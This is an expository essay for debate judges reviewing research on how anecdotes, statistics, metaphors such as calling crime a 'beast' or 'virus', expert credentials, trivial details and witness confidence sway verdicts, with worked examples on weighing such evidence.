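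Judges are rarely in danger themselves, which should help them use the statistics. But many of the disputes they hear concern illness, violence or ruin, and the people affected may be sitting in front of them.

Many older experiments also gave the anecdote an unfair advantage. *The Relative Persuasiveness Of Anecdotal, Statistical, Causal And Expert Evidence* (2002) describes a 1994 review by Baesler and Burgoon in which anecdotes were more persuasive in 13 of 19 studies and statistics in two. The anecdotes had often been longer, easier to follow and more vivid than the statistics. In an experiment that made the two kinds of evidence alike in these respects, Baesler and Burgoon found that statistics were more persuasive.

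In a further test in the 2002 paper, 160 train passengers rated how likely 20 claims were to be true. One claim was that relaxation rooms in offices sharply reduce sick leave. The anecdote described a man who hadn't called in sick since he started using one. The statistical version cited a large study in which companies with such rooms had 24% less sick leave. The texts were about equally long, and each passenger saw every type of evidence, attached to different claims. Anecdotes raised the ratings less than any other type of evidence. Because the result held across 20 claims, it is more informative than a result from the usual experiment with one story and one statistic.

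None of these explanations lets anyone confidently predict what will happen in a particular debate. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalysed the data from 30 meta-analyses, including Allen and Preiss's, with a method that lets the true effect vary from study to study. The advantage of statistics over stories fell from .101 to .044 and was no longer significant. They also estimated that the effect in a new, similar study would probably lie between −.307, a clear advantage for stories, and .385, a clear advantage for statistics.

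Even when O'Keefe and Hoeken looked at effects under one particular condition, such as a certain type of audience or message, 97% of these ranges included effects in both directions. They could do this only for meta-analyses with enough studies, and they did not test Freling and colleagues' distinction. Still, it would be unwise to treat that distinction as a rule for when debaters should use anecdotes or judges should distrust themselves.

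### What these effects mean in verdicts

An effect size means little to someone who has to pick a winner, but we can roughly convert it into a share of votes. Suppose judges' leanings follow a bell curve, each judge votes for the side he leans toward, and half would vote for a side if it used the less persuasive kind of message. The table shows what share would vote for that side if it used the more persuasive kind.

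| Comparison | Effect size | Share of votes, up from 50% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Vivid over dull, attitudes (Blondé and Girandola) | *d* = 0.31 | 62% |
| The same without extreme results | *d* = 0.17 | 57% |
| Statistics over stories (Allen and Preiss) | *r* = .101 | 58% |
| The same data reanalysed (O'Keefe and Hoeken) | *r* = .044 | 54% |
| Stories over other messages, attitudes (Oschatz and Marker) | *d* = 0.17 | 57% |
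| Stories over other messages, beliefs (Oschatz and Marker) | *d* = 0.02 | 51% |
| More evidence over less (O'Keefe and Hoeken) | *r* = .225 | 68% |

A small effect can therefore decide a close debate, but it matters less in a lopsided one, where a *d* of 0.2 would raise a side's share from 90% to only about 93%. The range of effects for statistics against stories is much more worrying than the average. By the same conversion, choosing statistics could raise a side's share to 80% in one setting and cut it to 26% in another.

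The last row is more encouraging. Of the 30 choices that O'Keefe and Hoeken examined, the amount of evidence was one of only two where the probable range stayed above zero. On average, people responded more strongly to additional evidence than to vividness or a story.

These conversions go beyond what the research tested, because most participants read or watched a single message with no opposing argument, and they weren't giving verdicts. For a judge deciding whether the wiring caused the fire, the closest outcome in these studies is belief, or a rating of how likely a claim is to be true. On that outcome, stories had no reliable advantage over other messages, and statistics generally did better than anecdotes. Stories do best on intentions, which usually meant something like planning to go for a cancer screening. A motion about whether a city should ban cars falls somewhere between belief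 and intention, because the judge needs beliefs about what the ban would do and an attitude toward the result.

However, a verdict also has consequences, and a judge might believe the insurer but still hesitate to ruin the owner. The reviews did not measure whether stories affect how judges go from belief to verdict, so their reassuring results on belief may not hold for verdicts.

### One patient among five thousand

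Stories and statistics are about equally persuasive, even though a statistic can summarise thousands of cases and an anecdote describes only one. If they move a judge equally far, he is probably giving the anecdote too much weight or the statistic too little.

*The Relative Persuasiveness Of Anecdotal, Statistical, Causal And Expert Evidence* describes an experiment, published in 2001, in which Hoeken asked people whether extra streetlights would reduce burglaries in a Dutch town. One group read that burglaries had fallen by an average of 42% in 48 towns with new lights. A second read about a 42% fall in one town that resembled theirs, and a third about the same fall in one town that didn't. All three groups found the claim equally believable. When Hoeken later asked how relevant the evidence was, people gave a lower rating to the town that didn't resemble theirs. They may have noticed this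 weakness only when the question drew their attention to it.

*The narrative bias revisited* treats this as a mistake about sample size, and the arithmetic is simple. Suppose 100 of 5,000 patients who took a drug had a serious side effect. The rate is

100 ÷ 5,000 = 2.00%.

A debater now describes one more patient, a young violinist who lost the feeling in her left hand. If she was not in the original study, adding her gives

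101 ÷ 5,001 ≈ 2.02%.

The patient's case should barely change the judge's estimate of the risk, and not at all if she was already among the 100 harmed patients in the statistics. Even an estimate of 2.02% is too high if the debater went looking for a harmed patient, since his opponent could just as easily have found one of the thousands who were unharmed.

A single case counts for more when there is little other evidence. If one of only ten patients on the drug had the side effect, an eleventh patient who also had it would raise the rate from 10% to about 18%. The judge would still need to know how the debater found that patient.

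Anecdotes can also gain influence relative to statistics over time. In experiments reported in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann, 2022), the effect of a story on people's beliefs faded by 33% over a day, and the effect of a statistic by 73%. Suppose a statistic first moves a judge's estimate by 20 percentage points and a story moves it by 10. At these average rates, the statistic's effect falls to 5.4 points by the next day and the story's to 6.7. Oschatz and Marker did not find that stories became more persuasive relative to other messages over time, but their comparison was not limited to statistics. A judge who will decide later can guard against this effect by writing down the figures, including how many cases they cover, and rereading them before he votes.

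### When one case should count heavily

If the manufacturer has said that the drug never causes nerve damage, the violinist's case, once confirmed, disproves that claim however many patients were unharmed, but it doesn't disprove a claim that nerve damage is rare. Debaters often treat an opponent's "rarely" as "never", so the judge should check what the opponent said.

Statistics are weak evidence that something never happens. If none of 5,000 patients suffered nerve damage, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.06%, or about 600 cases in a million patients. So a report of one case need not conflict with a large study that found none.

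A case must also show that the drug caused the harm. The violinist took it and then lost feeling in her hand, but some people lose feeling in a hand without taking the drug. Her case becomes much stronger if the feeling returned when she stopped taking it and disappeared again when she restarted. A nerve sample showing how the drug damaged the nerve would also help. Such evidence can prove that a mechanism exists, but it is little help in estimating how often that mechanism operates.

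Explaining how something works sometimes persuades people more than statistics do, and sometimes less. *The Relative Persuasiveness Of Anecdotal, Statistical, Causal And Expert Evidence* describes a 1996 experiment in which Slusher and Anderson tried to convince people that casual contact does not spread AIDS. An explanation of why saliva doesn't transmit the virus was more persuasive than statistics on families who had lived with an infected person. In a later experiment by Hoeken, about whether a cultural centre would make a profit, statistics on similar centres were more persuasive than reasons why this one should succeed. Judges can reasonably want both kinds of evidence, because a mechanism may operate too rarely to matter and a statistical pattern may have some other cause.

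A case can also reveal that the overall rate is the wrong one to use. Suppose the violinist has kidney disease, as did 50 of the 5,000 patients, and 40 of the 100 side effects occurred in those 50. The risk is then 80% for patients with kidney disease and about 1.2% for everyone else. The violinist's case doesn't establish either figure, but it gives the judge a reason to ask for them.

A rate of 2% does not describe what the side effect is like. If the judge had imagined a day of tingling, he can learn from the violinist's story how serious the harm can be. The story should change how much he cares about each case but barely change his estimate of how many cases there are. Her experience may also be the worst of the hundred, so he should ask whether it is typical.

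### Refusing to decide on a statistic alone

Judges can also give too little weight to statistics when they have no evidence about the particular case. Suppose a bus hits a parked car at night and drives off. The Blue Bus Company runs 80% of the buses on that road, and a rival runs the rest. If the car's owner sues Blue with no other evidence, it seems 80% likely that he is suing the right company. A civil court normally requires only that a claim be more likely than not, yet many people would refuse to make Blue pay.

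In *Naked Statistical Evidence of Liability* (1992), the psychologist Gary Wells asked mock jurors whether a bus company was liable. Some learned the company's share of the traffic. Others heard from a witness who identified one of its buses and whose accuracy rate matched that share. Both groups thought the company's bus was about equally likely to be responsible, but far fewer of those given the traffic figures were willing to hold the company liable. Their reluctance therefore did not come from misunderstanding the percentage.

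Wells suggested that people want evidence whose truth depends on what happened in the case. If the bus belonged to the rival company, the witness was wrong, but the traffic figures would be correct whichever company owned it. A bare percentage also gives jurors little to build a story from, which may make it harder for them to reach any verdict.

Some philosophers think the jurors are right. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that evidence of liability should be causally connected in a suitable way to the fact it supports. Seeing a blue bus leads a witness to say the bus was blue, but the accident did nothing to produce the traffic figures. Martin Smith has argued that if the witness were wrong, that would call for an explanation, such as poor light or a lie. With only the traffic figures as evidence, he argues, there would be nothing to explain if the bus turned out to be the rival's,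 because we already knew that one bus in five belonged to the rival.

David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher gave a more practical reason in 2012, which is that the law should give people an incentive to behave well. A company that pays for accidents according to its share of the traffic can't escape liability in any particular case by having driven carefully.

The reluctance can also lead to more wrong verdicts. If Blue were responsible for 80 of 100 accidents like this one, a court that always held Blue liable would get 20 cases wrong, and a court that always refused would get 80 wrong. It is also odd to trust a witness who is right 80% of the time but reject a figure that makes the claim 80% likely, since the witness's reliability is itself a statistic. But the first court would make Blue pay for all 100 accidents, while its rival would pay for none. Counting errors ignores the fact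 that all 20 of that court's mistakes fall on one company.

A judge may also have an ordinary reason for caution. If the car's owner offers only traffic figures, the judge may fairly wonder why he didn't ask for the timetable or have someone inspect the buses for damage. This missing evidence can lower the probability that his claim is true. But it can't explain Wells's result, because participants gave similar probabilities in both versions.

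In the restaurant case, suppose the insurer proved only that 70% of night fires at restaurants behind on their rent are arson. A court would have good reason to hesitate to call the owner an arsonist just because he belongs to that group. That concern hardly applies when nobody is on trial. If the question in a debate is how often such fires are arson, 70% is close to the answer. If a judge in an AI debate must say whether a particular fire was probably arson, and no one will be punished or made to pay, the judge should start from that figure and adjust it only for evidence about that fire.

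## Handling a claim that has been reframed as a metaphor

The owner's lawyer could also leave the fire-service figures alone and call the wiring a time bomb. The judge then concludes from what he knows about bombs that the wiring was bound to fail that night, though the lawyer never argues this.

### How a comparison suggests a remedy

The usual explanation of metaphorical framing is that people borrow causes and remedies from one subject and apply them to another. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) tested this idea on crime. They first asked 28 people how a city should deal with a real wild beast or a real virus. Everyone who imagined the beast wanted to catch it and then kill or cage it, while everyone who imagined the virus wanted to find its source and stop it spreading, for example with a vaccine or a hygiene campaign. If people reason about crime the same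 way, calling it a beast should make them favour police and prisons, and calling it a virus should make them favour schools, jobs and prevention.

Politicians and journalists use many metaphors of this kind. *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* gives the example of a "refugee flood", which suggests putting up fences because people hold back water with barriers.

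Thibodeau and Boroditsky also cite a case described by the criminal justice scholar George Kelling. Police hoping to trap a serial rapist withheld information that could have prevented some of his attacks on 11 girls over 15 months. Kelling blamed their habit of thinking of police work as a hunt. He may be right, but police could keep the same secret for ordinary investigative reasons, and it would take an experiment to separate the metaphor's effect from those reasons.

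### The beast and the virus

In Thibodeau and Boroditsky's first experiment, 485 students read a short report about Addison, a fictional city where yearly crimes had risen from 46,177 to more than 55,000 and murders from 330 to over 500. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and lurking in every neighbourhood, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city and plaguing every neighbourhood. The students then wrote down what Addison should do. According to *Metaphors We Think With*, 74% of the beast group emphasised enforcement, compared with 56% of the virus group.

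The students also underlined the part of the report that had influenced them most. Only 15 of the 485 underlined the metaphor, and most underlined the crime figures, which were the same in both versions. Thibodeau and Boroditsky conclude that the metaphor works without people noticing. An 18-point gap means that at least 18 students in 100 would have answered differently if they had read the other metaphor. The rest may have given the same answer either way, so they had no reason to underline it. But only about 3 in 100 underlined it, so most of the students whose answers depended on the metaphor either didn't notice its influence or didn't want to admit it.

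In a second experiment, 253 people read one of two reports that differed by a single word, calling crime either a "beast" or a "virus" ravaging the city. Of those who read "beast", 71% favoured enforcement, compared with 54% of those who read "virus".

To find out how the word has its effect, Thibodeau and Boroditsky next had people give a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report that contained neither word. This made no difference, with 64% and 65% favouring enforcement, so merely having beasts or viruses in mind wasn't enough to sway people. In another experiment, people chose one issue to investigate before advising the city. When the metaphor opened the report, 40% of those who read "beast" chose the police or the prisons, compared with 22% of those who read "virus". When it came in the last sentence, the figures were 31% and 36%, a difference that could easily be due to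 chance.

This suggests that an early metaphor affects how people interpret what follows. The report mentioned the city's "vulnerabilities" and weakened "defense systems", and the meaning of those phrases depends on whether a beast is attacking or a virus is spreading. But the evidence on timing comes from two experiments with fewer than 200 people each, so a judge shouldn't assume that a metaphor in a closing speech is harmless. A judge who has accepted a metaphor may also ask only the questions it suggests and then feel that he has looked into the matter.

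*Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013) tested whether calling crime a "beast" or a "virus" affects which policy people choose when they can see the alternatives instead of having to name a remedy themselves. The 939 participants chose from a list of four or five policies. Enforcement was the first choice of 42% of those who read "beast" and 31% of those who read "virus". In two of the three experiments behind these figures, people also had to recall the missing word in "Crime is a _____ ravaging the city of Addison". About half couldn't, but their choices matched the metaphor about as often as everyone else's.

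The list of policies had a larger effect than the metaphor. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky added neighbourhood watches to the list, which they counted as enforcement, the share of people choosing an enforcement policy rose by 31 points. This option was later central to a dispute over whether the metaphor had any effect.

### Four experiments that found no effect

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, pointed out that the earlier experiments had compared the two metaphors only with each other. Without a literal version, nobody could tell whether "beast" had made people more favourable to enforcement or "virus" had made them less so. They also noticed that later phrases in the report, such as "defense systems have weakened", fitted both metaphors and could sustain either one.

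In four experiments, participants read a report that described crime as a beast, a virus or a problem. Half saw the original supporting phrases and half saw plain replacements. The first three experiments, one in the Netherlands and two in the United States, had about 250 participants each. That was too few to detect a small effect reliably, so the fourth had 1,026.

The metaphor had no detectable effect in any of the four experiments, with or without the supporting phrases. In the largest experiment, 53% of those who read "beast" made enforcement their first choice, compared with 55% of those who read "virus" and 56% of those who read "problem".

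In the first two experiments, people ranked the policies both before and after reading the report. They favoured enforcement more afterwards, whichever word they had read. The average number of enforcement policies among their top two choices rose from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Dutch experiment and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the first American one. Steen and colleagues suggest that reading about crime makes people want more enforcement. That is plausible, but people may have changed their answers because the first ranking was about the country's top ten cities and the second was about one city where crime was rising fast.

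### The reply, and what survives

In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied that Steen and colleagues had put neighbourhood watches in the wrong category. In 2011, people rated that policy 59 on a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement). In 2014, a new group rated it 37, while ratings of the other four policies hardly changed. They suggest that public opinion shifted as the economic crisis eased and disputes over race and policing filled the news. However, the 2011 rating came from only 35 people and was barely above the midpoint, so the policy may never have been a clear case of enforcement.

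A later study combined the relevant groups from Steen and colleagues' fourth experiment with a new experiment, 876 people in total, and compared how often people chose each policy. Among those who read crime described as a "virus", 32% chose neighbourhood watches, compared with 20% of those who read "beast". If this policy counts as enforcement, "virus" appears to make people tougher on crime. If it counts as reform, the result is in the direction the theory predicts, with 34.0% choosing enforcement after "beast" and 29.6% after "virus".

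The reply shows that the fourth experiment is weaker evidence against the metaphor's effect than it first seemed, but it is not strong evidence for the effect either, because the result depends almost entirely on neighbourhood watches. Among people who chose any of the other four policies, about 43% favoured enforcement whether they had read "beast" or "virus". The economic policy, which the 2014 raters considered the most reform-oriented, was more popular after "beast" (24%) than after "virus" (18%).

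The gap between 34.0% and 29.6% is small enough that it would arise by chance about one time in six. Thibodeau and Boroditsky found a significant effect only in a statistical model that accounted for characteristics such as sex, age and politics. In that model the effect was close to zero for men, although the difference between men and women was not reliable.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky's last experiment is a cleaner test because it left out neighbourhood watches. In it, 521 people chose between more police patrols and school reform, and 61.0% chose patrols after reading the "beast" metaphor, compared with 53.4% after "virus". They report that significantly more than half of all choices matched the metaphor. But the 7.6-point gap between the two groups has a margin of error of about 8.5 points, so the true difference could be zero.

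The table gives the share choosing enforcement in each experiment. The shift is half the difference between the two groups, as in the fixed-evidence test.

| Experiment | "Beast" | "Virus" | Shift toward the metaphor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2011, several metaphorical phrases | 74% | 56% | 9 points |
| 2011, one word | 71% | 54% | 8.5 points |
| 2013, choosing from a list | 42% | 31% | 5.5 points |
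| 2014, Steen and colleagues' largest | 53% | 55% | −1 point |
| 2015, combined data with neighbourhood watches as reform | 34.0% | 29.6% | 2.2 points |
| 2015, patrols or school reform | 61.0% | 53.4% | 3.8 points |

The 2014 and 2015 combined figures share some participants, so they are not independent. The 2014 figure also has a margin of error of nearly 4 points, so it does not rule out a small shift in the predicted direction.

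The best explanation of the evidence is a small effect that depends on the wording and on the options people can choose from. A single word can probably sway some people, but Thibodeau and Boroditsky's early estimates look too high. In 2011 they reported that changing the metaphor made a bigger difference than whether someone was a Republican or a Democrat. By 2015 their own figures showed the opposite, with a gap of 5 to 7 points between the metaphors and 10 to 20 points between Republicans and everyone else.

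### Metaphors about other subjects

Research on other subjects also points to a small average effect. *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor* (Sopory and Dillard, 2002) pooled earlier experiments and found that metaphors changed attitudes slightly more than literal language did (*r* = .07). By the conversion used for stories and statistics, this would raise a side's share of votes from 50% to about 56%.

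The correlation was highest, at .42, when the metaphor was new, appeared early and stood alone, and the audience already knew the subject. That would raise the share to about 82%. Because the combination is so specific, the average probably rests on few experiments, so 82% is not a safe prediction for any particular debate. The finding about audience knowledge also conflicts with one suggestion from Steen and colleagues, that their metaphors may have failed because readers understood crime well enough without them.

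Sopory and Dillard compared six explanations for why metaphors persuade. The best-supported was that a metaphor helps people organise a message, which fits the finding that metaphors work better when they come early. They found no sign that metaphors make a speaker seem more competent or honest.

*Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) pooled 91 results on political messages, with 34,783 participants. Metaphors influenced beliefs and attitudes more than literal messages did, and the effect was larger when the metaphor shaped the whole message than when it appeared only in individual words. An example of a metaphor that shapes the whole message is a news story that covers an election as a race by reporting who is ahead in the polls, without using phrases like "neck and neck".

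A judge can easily miss such a message because it contains no colourful word to object to. But part of its larger effect may come from a difference in information. An article about who is ahead usually contains different facts from one about the candidates' policies, so comparing the two does not hold the evidence fixed.

Metaphors can have an effect on average but no direct effect in some experiments. *The Impact of Conventional and Novel Metaphors in News on Issue Viewpoint* (Boeynaems, Burgers and colleagues) compared familiar metaphors, new metaphors and literal wording in news stories. The wording had no direct effect on people's views of the issue, but it had indirect effects through how they perceived the text.

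Experimenters may also choose milder metaphors than politicians use. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017) reviewed 109 studies and found that scholars who analyse political language tend to examine more negative and extreme metaphors than experimenters do. Harsher metaphors might have larger effects, or those scholars might pick out the most striking examples.

### When the opponent answers

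In the experiments on Addison, each reader saw one report and heard no opponent, so the results don't directly show what a metaphor does in a debate. The closest task to a debate was in the 2013 paper, where Thibodeau and Boroditsky told 226 people that two city officials disagreed about crime, one calling it a beast and the other a virus. Asked to guess which policy each official supported, 87% picked an enforcement policy for the official who said "beast" and 40% did for the one who said "virus".

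So people can often tell what each metaphor implies when they see both, which should help a judge who hears two sides. But these participants only guessed what the officials wanted and didn't give their own preferences, so the task can't show whether the two metaphors would have cancelled each other out.

One way an opponent can respond is with a metaphor of his own. Keating suggests that a fresh metaphor can help a speaker challenge the usual way of describing an issue, but that conclusion comes from analysing politicians' language, not from measuring how listeners respond. If Addison's timing results are right, a counter-metaphor may also come too late, after the judge has interpreted the facts through the first one. Even if it works, the judge may only have replaced one set of unproved conclusions with another.

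Pointing out that the other side has used a metaphor may not help much. In the 2013 experiments, people who remembered the metaphor were no less affected than people who had forgotten it. Steen and colleagues also cite research in which metaphors were more persuasive when people recognised them.

It seems better to challenge the conclusion that the metaphor suggests than merely to reject the metaphor. Thibodeau and Boroditsky quote a 2010 column in which the economist Paul Krugman objected to the claim that a bill would "jump-start" the American economy. He wrote that the economy "isn't a stalled car", but he also identified the hidden conclusion, that recovery would soon follow, and argued that the country's problems would last much longer. Readers could then look for evidence about how long the problems were likely to last, whereas a mere denial that the economy was a car would have given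 them nothing to check.

A literal restatement can be unfair too. In 2015, Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked 248 people how severe different descriptions made crime seem. On a scale of about 100 points, "beast" scored 80 and "virus" 78, but "problem" scored only 58. "Horrific problem" scored 81. An opponent who replaces "beast" with "problem" therefore removes some of the seriousness along with the metaphor. If crime is that serious, this distorts the claim in the opponent's favour.

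### Restating the claim and checking what is left

Suppose a city is debating whether to ban holiday lets in its old town. A speaker who supports the ban calls the lets a cancer eating away at the neighbourhood. She adds that the number of holiday flats rose from 400 to 900 in five years, while the number of permanent residents fell by 600.

The judge first restates her claim in literal words of about the same strength: "Holiday flats have more than doubled in five years, 600 residents have gone, and the speaker considers this a grave harm to the neighbourhood." He then lists what the word "cancer" led him to assume and looks for evidence of each conclusion that doesn't depend on the metaphor:

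| Conclusion suggested by "cancer" | What would support it | What the speaker has shown |
|---|---|---|
| The number of flats will keep growing unless the city acts | Yearly figures and applications for new lets | A five-year increase, which may already have slowed |
| Holiday flats are driving residents out | Reasons why people left, or a comparison with a similar area | Two changes that happened over the same period |
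| Holiday flats do the neighbourhood no good | Figures on jobs and visitors' spending | Nothing |
| The city must remove all of them | A comparison between a ban and a limit on numbers | Nothing |

The judge can accept that the number of flats has grown a lot and give some weight to the claim that they drive residents out. But the speaker has given him no reason to prefer a ban to a limit. The idea that every flat must go came from the comparison with cancer, where leaving some of the disease behind is dangerous.

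She can state all four conclusions literally without weakening her case if she has evidence for them. If her case fails without the word "cancer", she was using the metaphor in place of an argument.

Her opponent may reply that tourism is the lifeblood of the old town. This implies that the neighbourhood would die without holiday flats, and the judge should check that in the same way, by asking how much the flats' guests spend and how many of them would otherwise stay in hotels. "Cancer" and "lifeblood" don't balance each other out, because one side may have good figures behind its metaphor and the other none.

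The judge should also check whether the speaker still relies on the comparison after dropping the word. If she no longer says "cancer" but says that the city must act "before the neighbouring streets go the same way", she is still assuming that holiday flats spread from street to street. The judge would need evidence for that too.

A judge can't check every metaphor by restating it literally. Thibodeau and Boroditsky cite an estimate that English speakers produce a new metaphor about every 25 words. Most are harmless, such as "the number of flats rose", and don't need restating. The check is worth the time when the metaphor suggests a cause, a prediction or a remedy that could change the verdict.

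Tournament judges face an extra difficulty because they shouldn't make rebuttals on a team's behalf. But they can list a speaker's conclusions without inventing an objection, since they only have to notice which ones she argued for and which she implied through the metaphor.

### When the comparison is a good argument

A metaphor deserves weight as an analogy when the two things work alike in the respect that matters. Thibodeau and Boroditsky mention a crime-prevention programme in Chicago, run by an epidemiologist, that treats crime as a contagious disease and tries to stop it spreading from person to person. Whether that analogy is fair depends on whether crime spreads this way.

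Suppose a debater calls gun violence contagious and produces police records. In the month after a shooting, the victim's close friends are five times as likely to be involved in another shooting as people of the same age and background on the same streets. The friends' risk was no higher than that of the comparison group before the shooting, and it falls back over the following months. These invented figures would be good evidence that one shooting can lead to another, for instance through revenge. Friends often share the same dangers, so without the comparison to similar people, the pattern might only show that some groups are always at greater risk.

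The analogy would then help the judge understand something the raw crime rate doesn't show. If each shooting leads on average to half a further shooting, one shooting eventually produces a total of

1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 2 shootings, including itself.

Preventing the first shooting would therefore prevent two on average. The analogy also suggests reaching the victim's friends within days of a shooting. A judge who ignored all this because "contagious" is a metaphor would be rejecting a sound argument.

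But he should accept only the parts of the analogy that the evidence supports. The records show that violence spreads, but not that the programme can stop it. To judge that, he would want to know what happened in places that tried it. The analogy can also support more than one remedy. People respond to infectious diseases with quarantine as well as prevention, so a debater who wanted longer prison sentences could use the same analogy to argue for them.

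## Judging credibility without being misled by manner

A debater who calls gun violence contagious may produce police records, but the judge usually has to trust her account of what they show. So judges also look at whether she sounds sure, gives exact details, talks like a specialist or holds a title.

These credibility cues are useful when reliable speakers show them more often than unreliable ones. Suppose 80% of reliable witnesses sound sure of themselves and 40% of unreliable ones do. Sounding sure then favours reliability by 2 to 1. If lawyers coach every witness until they all sound sure, the ratio falls to 1 to 1 and the cue becomes useless, even though the average witness sounds more convincing than before.

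### When judges fall back on cues

In the 1980s the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo described two routes to persuasion. On the central route, people examine the arguments and change their minds if the arguments are good. On the peripheral route, they rely on something simpler, such as the speaker's reputation. They take the central route only if they are motivated and able to think about the message. Shelly Chaiken proposed a similar theory, in which people can examine a message systematically, apply rules of thumb such as "experts are usually right", or do both. *The Relative Persuasiveness Of Anecdotal, Statistical, Causal And Expert Evidence* explains that in both theories, persuasion depends on the quality of the arguments when people are willing and able to examine them.

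Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman tested the role of motivation in 1981 by telling students about a proposed compulsory exam before graduation. Students who expected to take the exam responded mainly to the strength of the arguments, while those who thought it would start ten years later responded mainly to whether the proposal came from experts.

Most debate judges take the job seriously, so they are more likely to lack the ability to follow an argument than the motivation. A judge who can't follow an argument about combustion chemistry needs a simpler explanation, more time or a chance to ask questions, rather than a reminder to concentrate.

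Relying on a cue such as the speaker's training isn't always a mistake, because a judge who can't assess the subject may have no better evidence.

### Credentials and technical language

Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, tested whether jurors rely more on an expert's credentials when they are less able to follow the testimony. They showed 54 mock jurors a videotaped trial in which two scientists gave evidence on whether PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, could have caused a man's illness. They varied the complexity of the expert testimony and the strength of the expert's credentials. Better credentials made the expert more persuasive only when the testimony was highly complex. When it was simpler, jurors relied mainly on what the expert said.

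This is what the two-route theories predict, but with only about 13 or 14 jurors for each version, the experiment can't show precisely how much credentials matter. It does suggest that jargon could help a well-qualified speaker even if it impresses nobody, because a judge who can't follow the content falls back on the speaker's credentials. In the detective-story debates, Liu and colleagues estimated that jargon moved judges about 7 points toward the side using it, although that result could be due to chance.

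An expert's experience can have a similar influence. Palo Alto University's *Experience Trumps Science in Influencing Jurors* describes research in which mock jurors used a forensic scientist's experience to judge whether his findings were sound. The researchers suggest that experience reassures people who can't evaluate the findings themselves.

An expert may persuade people without giving a reason. In the experiment with 160 train passengers, one version of each claim quoted an authority who merely repeated it. For example, a professor described as a leading scholar of leisure and organisations wrote that relaxation rooms reduce sick leave. These endorsements raised the passengers' ratings about as much as statistics did. The passengers may have assumed that the professor had seen good studies. If so, a judge in their position should ask which ones.

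Credentials are most informative when the expert's field covers the exact question and people in that field regularly find out whether they were right. An electrician who repairs faulty junction boxes learns quickly if his diagnosis was wrong, but a fire investigator may never find out, because there is often no independent way to confirm how a fire started.

How a side found its expert matters too. Suppose each fire investigator would blame arson in 80% of deliberate fires and 20% of accidental ones. If the insurer asks one investigator and he says arson, his opinion favours arson by 4 to 1. But suppose the insurer asks five, who judge independently, and calls only one who says arson. In an accidental fire, the chance of finding at least one is

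1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67.

If the fire was deliberate, the probability that at least one of the consulted experts would call it arson is almost 1. The testimony now favours arson by only about 1.5 to 1, although the investigator who testifies is as qualified and sounds as sincere as before. A judge who can ask questions should therefore find out how many experts the side consulted and what the others thought.

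A debate judge can't count on the other side to expose a weak expert. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, cross-examination and opposing experts only sometimes help jurors see the flaws in research. Lawyers and professional judges also evaluate expert evidence poorly.

When a speaker uses jargon, it helps to ask her to restate the point in ordinary words and say what she would have expected to find if she were wrong. Suppose the insurer's investigator reports "extensive pyrolysis" in the kitchen, meaning that heat had broken down the wood. A wiring fire would do the same, so the finding doesn't favour either side. Technical terms are useful when they draw a distinction that everyday words miss, and an honest specialist may struggle to explain a difficult subject, so the judge shouldn't treat an awkward explanation as proof of a bluff.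 But he also shouldn't give her credit for a point he still can't connect to the dispute.

### Details that nobody needs

A witness who gives exact details can seem to have a good memory. Bell and Loftus (1988), in *Degree of Detail of Eyewitness Testimony and Mock Juror Judgments*, had mock jurors read cases in which eyewitnesses disagreed. In a civil case about a car that hit a pedestrian, the relative detail of the two accounts influenced whom the jurors believed and how they divided the blame. In a robbery and murder case, the detail in the prosecution witness's account affected the jurors' judgments of guilt. Some jurors reasoned that a witness who remembered a greater number of trivial details must also remember the culprit better.

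Their next paper, published in 1989, shows how strongly this inference can affect a verdict. In *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?*, Bell describes an experiment in which students read about a crime with two eyewitnesses. The prosecution's witness identified the defendant as the culprit, and the defence's witness said he wasn't. In one version, the defence witness recalled that the culprit had dropped "a few store items". In another, the items were "a box of Milk Duds and a can of Diet Pepsi".

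In some versions, the prosecution witness also admitted that she couldn't remember the items. Among students who read this admission, 47% convicted when the defence witness was vague, but only 6% did when the defence witness named the sweets and the drink. When nobody asked the prosecution witness about the items, the extra detail made no significant difference.

So the detail mattered when it made one witness's memory look better than the other's. But remembering a can of Diet Pepsi may be a poor sign of remembering a face. Bell cites a 1981 study by Gary Wells and Michael Leippe in which people who correctly identified a culprit remembered peripheral details less accurately, perhaps because they had been looking at his face. A lawyer can exploit the jurors' mistake by asking the other side's witness about trivial details she is unlikely to remember.

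The gap between 47% and 6% is probably unusual. In *Effects of Detail in Eyewitness Testimony on Decisions by Mock Jurors* (1997), Heath, Grannemann and colleagues had 283 students read about a convenience-store robbery. Details improved a witness's ratings when the opposing witness gave none, whether or not they were typical of such a shop. But Bell also reports four studies in which minor details had no significant effect on how honest people seemed.

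A detail is more useful if someone could have shown it to be false. Suppose the restaurant owner's neighbour says she saw him leave by the back door while a bakery van was blocking the alley. If the bakery's records put the van there at that time, she was probably in the alley. If she had said only that the sky looked gloomy, nobody could have proved her wrong. A dishonest witness can invent any number of details like that, and a language model can add them to a speech in seconds.

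Even a confirmed detail supports only part of what a witness says. The bakery's records don't show that the man she saw was the owner. To judge that, it would be better to ask how far away he was, how good the light was and how long she saw his face.

### How sure the speaker sounds

Confidence can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In *The dark side of easy questions*, Lewandowsky describes a study by Michael and Garry in which just changing the order of the questions altered witnesses' confidence. Mock jurors also had more faith in a witness's accuracy if she had started out confident. A lawyer can use this by asking easy questions first.

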